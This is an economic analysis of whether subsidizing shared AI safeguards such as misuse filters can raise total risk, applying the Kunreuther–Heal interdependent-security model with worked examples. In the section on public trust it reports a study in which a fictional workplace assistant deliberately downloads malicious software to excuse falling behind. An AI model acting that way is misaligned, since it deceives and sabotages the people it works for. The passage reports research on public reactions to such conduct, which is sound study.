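# Can subsidies for shared AI safeguards raise total risk? Interdependent security and the limits of wider adoption

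## What shared safeguards are and what it would mean for a subsidy to backfire

A shared safeguard is a protective tool or service that several organisations use in common. In artificial intelligence, the most familiar example is the misuse filter, software that screens requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, and blocks harmful ones. Another is the incident feed, through which members report failures, attacks or weaknesses to one another. Most users of these tools are deployers, organisations that offer an AI system to the public or to customers, whether or not they built the model. A deployer that takes up a shared safeguard is an adopter.

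Foundations and technology companies already give some of these tools away, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. A deployer's risk depends on others' precautions as well as its own, which economists call interdependent security. In Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal's 2003 model of it, firms may protect themselves too little, a subsidy can correct this, and wider adoption always lowers risk. A filter shared by hundreds of deployers may behave differently, because a single fault can disable it for all of them at once and attackers adapt to whatever is widely used. Subsidizing its adoption could then, in some conditions, raise total risk.

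### Ten companies and a free filter

In this example, whose numbers are invented, ten companies each run a chatbot with its own filter, which costs $100,000 a year. Each filter has a 10% chance each year of failing badly, meaning that somebody gets around it and uses the chatbot to do $10 million of damage. The ten filters differ, so they fail independently. When one fails, the company bears $2 million in lawsuits and lost business, and outside victims bear the other $8 million. A vendor now sells a better filter that costs $300,000 a year and has a 4% chance of failing each year.

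No company buys it, because switching costs an extra $200,000 and lowers the company's own expected loss by only $120,000 (six percentage points of $2 million). Yet the switch would lower the combined expected loss of all the companies by $600,000. The other $480,000 is an externality, which is a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others. The textbook remedy is for someone else to make up the difference. If a foundation pays the vendor's bill and offers the filter free, each company saves the $100,000 it used to spend and lowers its expected loss by $120,000, so all ten switch.

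Ten refusals formed a Nash equilibrium before the offer, meaning that no company could gain by changing its own choice alone, and ten acceptances form one after it. The example is unusually simple because each company can decide without considering what the other nine do.

Sometimes one party's decision to adopt a safeguard gives others more reason to adopt it. An incident feed with one member is useless, but each new member brings reports that make joining more attractive to the next. Economists call such choices strategic complements. They can produce two equilibria, one in which nobody joins and one in which everybody does, and subsidizing a few early members may be enough to get everyone to join. In other cases, one party's precaution replaces another's. If nine companies install strong filters and would-be misusers lose interest in chatbots, the tenth is safer without having done anything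 and has less reason to pay for a filter. Such choices are strategic substitutes, and a subsidy loses part of its effect because protecting some parties leads others to take fewer precautions.

Reinforcement helps adoption spread, but it doesn't guarantee that total harm falls. Suppose that misusers, instead of losing interest, move from the nine companies with the filter to the tenth. The tenth company now has a strong reason to install the filter, so the choices are complements, and a funder watching adoption figures would see quick success. But until the tenth company installed it, some of the apparent gain at the other nine would have been harm that had moved to the tenth.

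### The filters that deployers can share in late 2026

The easiest way to get a filter is to use someone else's. OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint, a web service that takes text or images and returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, such as harassment and instructions for self-harm. Developers decide what to do with the scores, but some limits are the same for everyone who uses the service. Several categories, including advice on committing illegal acts, cover only text, so an image sent without text scores zero in them.

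The free tier of Microsoft's content-safety service covers 5,000 text records and 5,000 images a month, with up to 1,000 characters per record. The standard tier charges for use. Customers who reach the free tier's limit lose the service instead of being charged. Microsoft also offers a $200 credit for trying its cloud services generally, which expires after 30 days.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells its filter. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks the user's input and then the model's response against rules the customer has chosen, and replaces anything that breaks them with a preset message. It works with any text or image model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut in the price of content filtering, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units. A price cut is a subsidy only if the new price is below the cost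 of supply, and outsiders can seldom tell whether it is.

AWS applies updates to the underlying models automatically, and OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint. An improvement therefore reaches every customer without any effort from them, and a mistake in an update would reach them all too.

Deployers that prefer to run a filter themselves can download an open-weight safety classifier, a model whose trained parameters are public. *Opir* (2026), a paper on one such classifier, describes the field as dominated by adapted general-purpose language models, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. In August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes it as a model of 3 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The deployer writes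 its policy as a yes-or-no question in ordinary language, and the model returns the probability of a yes. In October the company Musubi released PolicyLM. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) reports that it scores a message against several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard under a licence that permits commercial use.

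A guard model with free weights still costs money to run. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need graphics processors to run at a usable speed, because each check takes seconds on an ordinary processor. For a small deployer, running the model can be the larger part of the total cost.

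Much of the free supply now comes through ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that builds open-source safety software for online platforms. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists three offerings. Osprey is a rules engine for detecting abuse in real time, and Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it. Coop is a workspace in which staff review flagged material. The ROOST Model Community distributes open safety models, including gpt-oss-safeguard and PolicyLM. Coop is software built around a filter, but it has built-in connections to detection tools from Google, OpenAI and Meta, so platforms that install it will often end up with the same detectors. Industry groups also supply tools. The Open Secure AI Alliance collects code from its members and has proposed an exchange for incident reports. It had more than 120 member organisations by August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure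 AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

Shared safeguards are clearly concentrated for one kind of harm. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to recognise child sexual abuse images that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI added another classifier in November 2026 and published an account of its weaknesses, which include images of the youngest children.

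There are far more text filters to choose from, but they are probably less varied than their number suggests. AprielGuard was trained partly on WildGuardMix, a public dataset, and PolyGuard builds on the same data. The small classifiers in the *Distillation Recipe* paper were also trained on WildGuardMix, with Llama Guard 3 as their teacher. Deployers that use differently named filters may therefore share some blind spots.

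### Who pays

OpenAI bears the running cost of its endpoint and provides the new image classifier free to organisations that apply and meet its conditions. Mistral and the other developers of open-weight models pay for training, while the adopter pays for computing. ROOST depends on donors. Philanthropies and technology companies gave roughly its first $27 million, for four years of operations. Coop started as the commercial product of a startup called Cove. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) reports that philanthropic donors financed the purchase of Cove's technology in July 2025, and that ROOST then spent several months rebuilding it so that any organisation could host it. ROOST is a registered American charity and gifts to it are tax-deductible, so the US Treasury also bears part of the cost.

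In this report, a subsidy is any arrangement in which someone other than the adopter pays part of the cost of supplying the safeguard, whether through free provision, a grant to the supplier or the adopter, usage credits or tax relief. The donor's motive does not affect the analysis. A company that gives away a filter to win customers for its models changes a deployer's incentives in much the same way as a foundation that gives one away out of concern for the public.

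### Four outcomes and a definition of backfire

Judging a subsidy requires being clear about what it is supposed to improve. The number of adopters is the easiest measure to report. Total expected loss is the average loss summed over all deployers and the third parties harmed. The chance of a very large loss needs its own measure, because two situations with the same average loss can differ greatly in how often the damage occurs all at once. Total cost is the expected loss plus all spending on the safeguard, including the subsidy.

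For the ten companies, these four measures give different results. Take a very large loss to be $50 million or more in a year. With ten separate filters, that requires at least five independent failures in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.16%, or one in 600. If all ten companies use the same filter, a single failure, which has a probability of 4%, causes a loss of $100 million. The table shows this result beside two variants, which also use invented numbers.

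| Illustration | Adopters | Total expected loss per year | Chance of losing $50 million or more | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy, ten separate filters | 0 | $10 million | 0.16% | $11 million |
| Free shared filter, 4% chance of failure | 10 | $4 million | 4% | $7 million |
| The same filter, but at $900,000 per company | 10 | $4 million | 4% | $13 million |
| Free shared filter at $300,000, which attackers single out: 12% chance of failure | 10 | $12 million | 12% | $15 million |

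In the second row, the subsidy cuts the expected loss by 60% but makes a very large loss about 25 times as likely. The filter in the third row gives the same protection but is more expensive, so the scheme costs more than it saves. The last row is the worst, since the new filter fails more often than the ones it replaced, perhaps because attackers try harder to find a flaw that gives them access to ten systems. The companies would still accept this filter because of the same externality that justified the subsidy. Each company saves $100,000 on its old filter and takes on only $40,000 of additional expected loss, while the victims take on $160,000.

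A subsidy backfires when it leaves total expected loss, or the chance of a very large loss, higher than it would have been without the subsidy. A subsidy that merely costs too much is wasteful but does not backfire in this sense. The second row does meet the definition, because the chance of a very large loss rises, though many people would accept that in exchange for a lower average loss. Whether they should depends on whether ten incidents at once are worse than ten spread over a decade. If simultaneous failures overwhelm the police, hospitals or insurers, the harm is greater than $100 million, and the lower average may not justify the risk. If they don't, the average is what matters and the subsidy is a good one.

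Whether a subsidy backfires depends on what protection the companies would have had without it. In the illustration, the chance of a very large loss rises because the companies replaced ten separate filters with a common one. If they had started with no filters, and a failure of the free filter merely returned each of them to its earlier exposure, even the worst year would have been no worse than before, as long as attackers and the companies' other precautions stayed the same. Some real adopters start with their own safeguards and others with none. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes small teams as choosing between expensive vendors, tools of their own and no safety infrastructure. Kyodo, a messaging platform, moved to Coop from a system it was building in-house.

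### What the published results measure

Kyodo's experience is typical of the evidence suppliers publish. The platform pays $260 a month to run the free software, 60% less than the alternatives, and in the first two weeks it caught 19 threats to child safety that it would otherwise have missed. Another organisation, with tens of millions of users, told ROOST that Coop had cut its safety team's costs by about 95%. The supplier reports real benefits to individual adopters, but this evidence doesn't show where the offenders went next or whether the adopters now share a weakness.

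Even the number of adopters is uncertain. ROOST acknowledges that some organisations run Coop without telling it. Downloads are a poor substitute because one automated system may fetch the same file many times. ROOST counts 90.5 million downloads a month for one open image filter, which cannot be the number of deployers. Incident reports could make a successful subsidy look like a failure. ROOST warns in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that reports of abuse may rise when more organisations have good detection tools, even if the amount of abuse does not.

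A proper test would compare deployers that received a subsidy with similar ones that did not, and would also count the harm at deployers outside both groups, in case attackers had moved there. It would have to run for a long time. If a shared filter has a 4% chance a year of failing for everyone, there are about two chances in three that no such failure will occur during a ten-year study, and the results would then show only the benefits. The figures that accompany today's free filters measure adoption, cost and detection at individual organisations, not the effect of a subsidy on total risk. The arguments for and against the claim that subsidies for AI safeguards can backfire therefore both rest on theory and on evidence from other fields in which many parties depend on the same protection.

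## The Kunreuther–Heal model of interdependent security

In December 1988 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Whoever planted it had checked the suitcase in at Malta with a different airline. The suitcase changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow, and nobody inspected it at either airport. Pan Am could have searched every bag its own passengers checked in and still have lost the aircraft, because no airline except El Al searched bags that arrived from other carriers.

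In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Kunreuther and Heal modeled this weakness and found that identical firms often face two stable outcomes, one where all of them invest in protection and one where none does.

### Two airlines

The December 2002 preprint of the article, Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002), starts with two identical airlines. Each decides once whether to install a system that screens the bags it checks in, and each wants to keep its average cost as low as possible. Four quantities matter:

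- p is the probability, on any trip, that an airline without screening loads a bomb that explodes on its own plane.
- q is the probability that it loads a bomb and passes it to another airline, where it explodes.
- L is the loss to the airline whose plane the bomb destroys.
- c is the cost of screening per trip.

The transferred risk q covers the whole chain of events from check-in to explosion. In an April 2002 draft, Kunreuther and Heal defined it more narrowly, as the chance that an airline passes on a dangerous bag it has already accepted, and used different numbers in their example.

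Kunreuther and Heal assume that an airline's screening stops every bomb in bags checked in with that airline, but none in bags transferred from the other airline, because there is no time to check those between flights. They also assume that a second explosion adds nothing to the loss from the first. The expected costs are then as follows.

| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | A: c<br>B: c | A: c + qL<br>B: pL |
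| A does not screen | A: pL<br>B: c + qL | A: pL + (1 − p)qL<br>B: pL + (1 − p)qL |

The factor (1 − p) appears because a bomb from B matters to A only if A has not already lost the plane to a bomb of its own.

If B screens, A pays c if it screens and expects to lose pL if it doesn't, so it screens when c is less than pL. If B does not screen, A expects to lose c + qL if it screens and pL + (1 − p)qL if it doesn't. Subtracting qL from both leaves c and pL − pqL, so A screens only when c is less than pL(1 − q). This threshold is lower because A's screening prevents no loss when a bomb from B would have destroyed the plane anyway.

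Kunreuther and Heal's example uses p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. The probabilities are far too high for real airlines, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | A: 185<br>B: 185 | A: 285<br>B: 200 |
| A does not screen | A: 200<br>B: 285 | A: 280<br>B: 280 |

The cost of screening, 185, lies between the thresholds of 180 and 200. If both airlines screen, each pays 185 and would face an expected loss of 200 if it stopped, so neither stops. If neither screens, each expects to lose 280 and would face 285 if it started, so neither starts. Both situations are therefore Nash equilibria. Each airline would be 95 better off if both screened than if neither did, but an airline that started alone would be 5 worse off. Starting alone would also cut the other airline's expected loss by 80, but the airline that starts has no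 reason to take that benefit into account.

Two identical airlines never settle into an outcome where only one screens. If screening is worth the money to one airline when the other is unprotected, it is worth even more to the other, because the first is protected. An outcome where only one screens becomes possible when their costs differ by at least pqL, which is 20 here. For example, if screening costs one airline 170 and the other 210, the first will screen whatever the other does, and the second never will.

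### From two firms to many

With more airlines, each one can receive a bomb from several others. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a bag changes airlines only once and is equally likely to go to any of the others. Among three airlines, an unprotected one therefore sends a bomb to a particular neighbour with probability q/2, or 5% in the example. A protected airline with two unprotected neighbours faces a 5% chance of a bomb from the first, plus a 5% chance from the second in the 95% of cases where the first sends none. Its total risk is 9.75%, which gives an expected loss of 97.5.

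For n airlines, the chance that a bomb arrives from any particular neighbour is q/(n − 1). The chance that none arrives from any of the n − 1 neighbours is [1 − q/(n − 1)]ⁿ⁻¹. If no other airline screens, the expected loss that the others impose on a protected airline is therefore

X = L{1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]ⁿ⁻¹}.

An airline that screens has an expected cost of c + X, and an airline that does not has one of pL + (1 − p)X, so screening is worthwhile when c is less than p(L − X). For ten airlines, X is 95.7 and the threshold is 180.9. Adding airlines hardly changes the result, because each bomb can destroy only one plane and the same danger is divided among more airlines.

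Computer networks behave very differently. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, compare the bomb to the parcel in a game of pass the parcel, which stops with one player. A virus copies itself and can damage every machine it reaches. In this version p is the probability that an unprotected computer catches a virus from outside, and q is the probability that it catches one and spreads it to all the others. Protection guards a machine against outside attack but not against the internal network, which it treats as friendly. A machine escapes harm from its n − 1 unprotected neighbours with probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected loss they impose is

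X = L[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹].

The table applies both formulas to the same values of p, q and L. The threshold is the highest cost at which a firm would protect itself if nobody else did.

| Number of firms | Airlines: loss imposed by others | Airlines: threshold | Network: loss imposed by others | Network: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 180 | 100 | 180 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 180.9 | 612.6 | 77.5 |
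| 50 | 95.3 | 180.9 | 994.3 | 1.1 |

The preprint has two misprints. It gives the loss imposed on each of ten airlines as 19.1, which is p times the correct figure, and the threshold in the passage on fines as 80.9 instead of 180.9.

In a network of 50 unprotected machines, the chance that none of the other 49 harms a given machine is about 0.6%. Its owner gains from protection only in those cases, so a product that would save an isolated owner 200 is worth about 1. As the network grows, this value falls towards zero, so a product at any positive price eventually isn't worth buying for an owner who expects nobody else to buy it. The same product is worth the full 200 to an owner whose neighbours all have it. At any price between about 1 and 200, the 50-machine network can therefore remain either fully protected or completely unprotected.

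Airlines never reach this point. Even if q were 1 and the number of airlines were very large, the loss imposed by others would approach only 63% of L, and screening would keep 37% of the value it has for an isolated airline. (Heal and Kunreuther's introduction gives 63% as the share that remains, but their formula gives 37%.)

Fire in an apartment building falls between the two. The insurance agent for the building where Heal lived told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts and damages two floors above and two below. For example, if fire can reach a flat from only four others and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold is 131, however tall the building is. How far the incentive falls depends on how many others can pass on the harm, which may be far fewer than the whole population.

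### Prisoner's dilemmas, vaccines and burglar alarms

When screening costs 185, the airlines face a coordination problem, because each does better by screening if it expects the other to screen. Trust can be enough to solve this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, even though both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' international association could have required its members to screen, and that members could have refused bags from any airline that did not.

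A higher cost turns the same model into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose screening costs 240. Even if the other airline screens, each would rather accept an expected loss of 200 than pay that. So neither screens, and each expects to lose 280, although each would pay only 240 if both screened. A promise to screen no longer helps, because each airline would gain by breaking it. With Kunreuther and Heal's numbers, the airlines have a coordination problem at costs between 180 and 200 and a prisoner's dilemma between 200 and 280. Below 180 both screen without any help, and above 280 they are better off without screening.

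Vaccination and baggage screening both make others safer, but they have opposite effects on others' incentives to take the same precaution. A vaccine protects a person against infection by other people, which is the danger that other people's vaccinations remove. If everybody else has had the vaccine and the disease can come only from another person, the last person has no reason to get it. The usual result is a stable mixture, in which some people get the vaccine and others rely on them. Screening, by contrast, protects an airline against the bags it checks in itself, and that protection becomes more valuable as the danger from other airlines falls.

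A visible burglar alarm also differs from baggage screening in that it makes the neighbours less safe. If a burglar picks one of ten houses at random, each has a 10% chance of a break-in. If one house displays an alarm and the burglar avoids it, the chance for each of the others rises to about 11%. As with baggage screening, the neighbours then have more reason to buy alarms, but only because their risk has risen.

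| Precaution | Effect on others' risk | Effect on others' reason to do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage screening | Lowers it | Strengthens it |
| Vaccination | Lowers it | Weakens it |
| Visible burglar alarm | Raises it | Strengthens it |

### The model applied to AI deployers

Researchers have begun to apply the model to AI. For instance, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases a theorem about underinvestment in security on the Kunreuther–Heal externality. For deployers choosing a misuse filter, the model's four quantities translate roughly as follows.

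| Quantity | Meaning for an AI deployer |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that somebody misuses the deployer's own system and the deployer suffers a serious loss |
| q | The chance that a failure at this deployer causes such a loss at another one |
| L | Lawsuits, fines, lost customers or exclusion from a market |
| c | Fees, computing, staff time and the harmless requests that the filter blocks by mistake |

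The parameter q is the hardest of these to determine. Airlines hand bags to one another, whereas AI deployers are mostly competitors with separate systems. A weakly protected deployer can still harm the others in several ways, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Stolen credentials provide the clearest case. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications, traced an April 2026 breach to Context.ai, a small AI tool that one of its employees used. An attacker who had compromised the tool took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter Vercel's systems and decrypted some customers' settings. Vercel warned that the same compromise might have affected hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations. The case resembles the computer network, or perhaps the apartment fire, because the damage could reach only organisations with some connection to the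 tool. A misuse filter would not have prevented the breach, since the weakness lay in account security. AI systems can also cause such harm directly. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported one case in July.

Deployers also share users, including malicious ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a growing number of cases in which people appeared to combine several AI models. One influence operation, probably of Russian origin, used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title added that such activity is seldom confined to one platform. A scammer who gets usable text from a careless deployer may therefore take it to a careful one for translation or images, and the careful deployer may share the blame. These cases show that people move between models,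 but they give no value for q because they don't show how often the second company loses anything.

Public trust is a more speculative route, with experimental evidence for only part of it. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked 720 people to read about a workplace assistant. In some versions the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Readers of those versions thought worse of chatbot assistants in general if the culprit was a chatbot, and worse of human assistants if it was a person. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the questions concerned all AIs or all humans. Readers still thought worse of AIs in general after an AI's misconduct, but a person's misconduct no longer lowered their opinion of humans in general. Both experiments measured opinions about an invented event,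 and people who think less of chatbots may keep using them.

One company's failure can also burden the rest of its industry by prompting regulation. By early January 2026 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026) in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'*. The European Commission opened an investigation, and in May EU legislators agreed on a ban on nudification apps that also requires other providers to build in safeguards, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Grok may not have been decisive, since one of the legislators responsible said they were also filling a gap in the law.

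Careful companies may have lost very little from that ban. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that most providers already had protections and that their costs would be "minimal". The large fines fall on companies that break the rules, so they are part of a deployer's own risk. The loss passed on to other companies is the cost of showing that they comply. Kunreuther and Heal use the same L for both kinds of loss, which makes sense for a bomb but probably exaggerates the transferred risk here.

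The model also fits AI less well because it assumes that a loss can happen only once. An airline's screening is wasted if a bomb transferred from another airline destroys the plane anyway, but a deployer can suffer more than one costly incident. If losses simply add up, a filter that prevents the deployer's own incidents is worth pL, or 200 in the example, whatever the other deployers do. One deployer's failure still harms others, so the externality remains, but the coordination problem disappears and the incentive to adopt the filter no longer vanishes in a large network. The original reasoning applies best to losses that a company cannot suffer twice, such as bankruptcy or removal from the market. A moratorium on a whole class of AI products would be such a loss for every deployer at once. Heal and Kunreuther's closest parallel is a company in which one division can ruin all the others,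 as a single trader in Singapore ruined the British bank Barings.

Unlike baggage screening, a misuse filter may stop some of the harm that arrives from other firms, because it checks every request, including those from people who have already used another deployer's system. This can reverse the incentives. Suppose, using the airline numbers, that protection blocked transferred harm as well as the firm's own. It would be worth 280 to a firm whose neighbour was unprotected and only 200 to one whose neighbour was protected. At a price of 240, exactly one of the two firms would buy it, and the choice would resemble vaccination. Filters cannot prevent harm that spreads through a loss of public trust or new regulation, so the airline version describes those routes better. I expect most deployers to face both kinds of harm, so it is unsafe to assume that early adoption will lead the rest to adopt.

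Most importantly for the case for subsidies, the only victims in Kunreuther and Heal's basic model are the firms. They mention that a collapsing building also harms people other than its owners and that this may justify building codes. If outsiders bear four-fifths of a total loss of 1,000, as in the earlier chatbot illustration, a deployer's thresholds fall from 200 and 180 to 40 and 36. Deployers would turn down many worthwhile filters even if they fully trusted one another to buy them.

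Deployers differ from one another, unlike the identical airlines in the model. A company with its own safety team and a startup with five employees face different costs and pose different risks to others. Heal and Kunreuther extend the model to firms that differ in these ways and find that one influential firm's decision to invest in protection can sometimes lead all the others to invest.

### Five assumptions that matter for a shared filter

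The five simplifications below rule out ways in which wider protection could do harm, so they matter more than those that affect only the size of the model's results.

- Protection removes a firm's own risk completely. An airline that screens its bags never loads a bomb, whereas a real misuse filter lets some harmful requests through.
- Failures are independent. The formulas multiply together the chances of escaping harm from each neighbour, which is correct only if a failure at one firm makes a failure at another no more likely. Deployers that rely on the same filter can fail together.
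- Attack probabilities are fixed. The values of p and q stay the same however many firms protect themselves. Heal and Kunreuther call this a simplification, since terrorists look for the airline with the weakest security.
- The number of firms is fixed. In practice a free filter might allow companies to launch AI products that they could not otherwise have afforded to make safe enough to sell.
- Other precautions do not change. An airline that installs a scanner keeps its guards and its checks on staff. A deployer that receives a free filter might decide that it can manage with fewer human reviewers.

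## How a subsidy works in the model, and why it cannot raise risk there

When screening costs 185, neither of Kunreuther and Heal's two airlines starts, because screening alone would leave it 5 worse off. If a funder offers each airline slightly more than 5, screening becomes worthwhile even if the other does nothing. Both then screen, and the expected loss of 280 that each one faced disappears.

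### The smallest subsidy that works

Let G be the amount a funder pays to each firm that invests in protection. Suppose nobody else invests, and let X be, as before, the expected loss that the unprotected others impose on a protected firm. A firm that takes the money and invests has an expected cost of c − G + X. A firm that does neither expects to lose pL + (1 − p)X. Investing is the cheaper choice when

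c − G + X < pL + (1 − p)X,

which rearranges to

G > c − p(L − X).

p(L − X) is the threshold from the previous section, the most a firm would pay for protection if it had to buy first. The subsidy has to cover only the gap between this threshold and the price. The table gives the gap at a price of 185, again with p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000.

| Firms | Threshold if nobody else invests | Smallest subsidy per firm |
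|---|---|---|
| 2 airlines | 180 | 5 |
| 10 airlines | 180.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 networked computers | 77.5 | 107.5 |
| 50 networked computers | 1.1 | 183.9 |

With 50 computers the funder pays almost the full price. But in every row, protection is worth 200 to a firm once all the others have it. If the firms face the same choice again each year, the funder can stop paying after the first year and no firm will have a reason to drop out.

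If screening costs 240, the subsidy has to be permanent. An airline needs a subsidy of more than 60 to start screening and more than 40 to continue, even when its neighbour also screens. Similarly, a three-year grant that makes a filter free could solve the problem permanently if adopters would pay for the filter themselves once others had it. Otherwise, they would drop it when the grant ended.

When the price is 185, a funder might not have to spend anything. It could promise 6 to any airline that screens while the other does not. An airline that screens alone would then have a net cost of 279, against 280 if it does nothing. Each airline therefore screens regardless of what it expects the other to do, and because both screen, the funder pays nothing. This works only if the airlines believe the promise and the price is below 200.

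A fine changes the decision in the same way. If an airline that doesn't screen has to pay F, its expected cost rises to pL + (1 − p)X + F, and F must exceed the same c − p(L − X). Kunreuther and Heal point out that, unlike a subsidy, a fine that works is never paid. If screening costs 240, a subsidy of just over 60 per airline costs the funder about 120 and leaves each airline paying about 180. The equivalent fine leaves each airline paying the full 240 and costs the government only the expense of enforcement. Either way, each airline pays less than the 280 it would otherwise expect to lose. But only a government, or an association with power over its members, can levy fines, so a foundation that wants deployers to use a filter has to rely on subsidies.

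### Tipping, cascades and critical coalitions

The funder could also subsidize only one of the two airlines. Once that airline screens, the other's threshold rises from 180 to 200, so it pays the 185 for screening without a subsidy. This is tipping, a change by one or a few parties that makes it worthwhile for all the rest to follow. Economists have since run laboratory experiments in which only some of the firms are subsidized.

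When firms are identical, it doesn't matter which one the funder picks. Heal and Kunreuther show how much the choice can matter when firms differ, using an example with three airlines and a loss of 1,000. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10% chance of loading a bomb that destroys their own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to another airline. Airline 3 has a 50% chance of passing one on. A transferred bomb is equally likely to go to either of the other two airlines, so airline 3 has a 25% chance of passing one to each of them, while airlines 1 and 2 each have a 5% chance of passing one to each of the others. Airlines 1 and 2 would each pay 85 for screening.

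| Who else screens | Loss that others impose on airline 1 | Highest price airline 1 would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 287.5 | 71.25 |
| Airline 2 only | 250 | 75 |
| Airline 3 only | 50 | 95 |
| Both | 0 | 100 |

Airline 1 will not pay 85 to screen if no other airline screens, or if only airline 2 does. It will pay if airline 3 screens, and so will airline 2, which is in the same position as airline 1. Heal and Kunreuther give the third threshold as 90 because they do not halve airline 2's transfer probability in that row. Their conclusion still holds, since 85 is below both 90 and the corrected figure.

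The example does not specify airline 3's screening cost. Suppose it is 96, and that airline 3 has the same 10% risk of losing its own plane to a bomb it loads. If nobody else screens, airline 3 will screen only if its cost is below 90.25. A subsidy of just over 5.75 is therefore enough to make it screen, and the other two airlines will then screen without a subsidy. A funder that started with the small airlines would have to pay 13.75 to the first and 10 to the second before airline 3 would screen without a subsidy.

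Heal and Kunreuther define a critical coalition as a group of firms whose switch to investing leads all the others to follow. The coalition is minimal if no smaller group within it would be enough. In the illustration, airline 3 is a minimal critical coalition by itself, and airlines 1 and 2 together form a more expensive one. If each firm is equally likely to harm any of the others, Heal and Kunreuther advise looking for the firms that impose the largest externalities. But a firm that would refuse to invest even if all the others did has to be in the coalition, however little harm it spreads, because nothing the others do will change its decision.

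Sometimes the others follow one at a time, which is called a cascade. Suppose that airline 2's cost is 97 instead of 85. When airline 3 starts to screen, airline 1 follows because its cost of 85 is below its threshold of 95, but airline 2 does not. Once airline 1 joins, airline 2's threshold rises to 100 and it joins too. (Heal and Kunreuther use a cost of 95 for the slower airline, which equals the corrected threshold, and they reverse the order in which the two small airlines join.) Kunreuther and Heal later showed that tipping and cascades can occur in a much wider class of games, in which a move by one player increases the others' gain from making the same move.

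For AI, the equivalent of airline 3 would be a deployer, not necessarily the largest, whose weak protection endangers many others. To find it, a funder would have to estimate q for each deployer, which isn't possible with the present evidence.

### Short-sighted firms and attacks that arrive over time

The firms in the 2003 model face danger only once. If attacks continue, a firm that protects itself may only delay its loss until an attack reaches it through a neighbour. The value of that delay depends on the firm's discount rate, which is how much less weight it gives to future losses than to present ones. Bier and Gupta (2005) studied this with two firms in *Myopic Agents and Interdependent Security Risks*.

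In their model, direct attacks hit an unprotected firm at an average rate of λ per year. An attack on one firm spreads to the other with probability q, so q has a different meaning here from the one it had for the airlines. Protection costs C, paid at the start, and stops direct attacks but not those that spread from the neighbour. If attacks of both kinds reach a firm at a total rate Λ and its discount rate is r, the present value of its expected loss is

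∫ L · Λe^(−Λt) · e^(−rt) dt = LΛ/(Λ + r),

where the integral runs over all future times t. The rate Λ is λ + qλ if neither firm invests, λ if only the neighbour does, qλ if only the firm itself does, and zero if both do.

In an invented example, λ is 0.1 (one direct attack every ten years on average), q is 0.5, L is 1,000 and C is 400. A firm with a discount rate of 5% expects to lose 667 if it is unprotected beside a protected neighbour, so it pays 400 for protection. Beside an unprotected neighbour, it expects to lose 750 if it does nothing, but its total cost is 900 if it invests, because it pays 400 and still expects to lose 500. A neighbour with a discount rate of 50% never invests, because protection is worth at most 167 to it, so the more patient firm doesn't invest either. If the neighbour had invested, the patient firm would have paid 400 instead of expecting to lose 750.

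Bier and Gupta list several reasons for a high discount rate, including the threat of bankruptcy. Among deployers, the obvious example would be a startup with six months of money left.

Extremely patient firms also invest only if their neighbours do. With a discount rate of 0.1%, protection is worth 990 beside a protected neighbour but only 13 beside an unprotected one, because there the loss will almost certainly come eventually and the firm cares little about when. *Subsidies in interdependent security with heterogeneous discount rates* (2007) combines this analysis with the question of which firms to subsidize.

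### Free protection for some of the firms

That question is the main subject of Zhuang and Bier (2005), in *Subsidized Security and Stability of Equilibrium Solutions in an N-Player Game*, who extend the model to any number of firms and let a third party give some of them free protection. Let sᵢ be 1 if firm i invests and 0 if it does not. Attacks then reach firm i at the rate

Λᵢ = (1 − sᵢ)λ + qλ × (number of other firms without protection),

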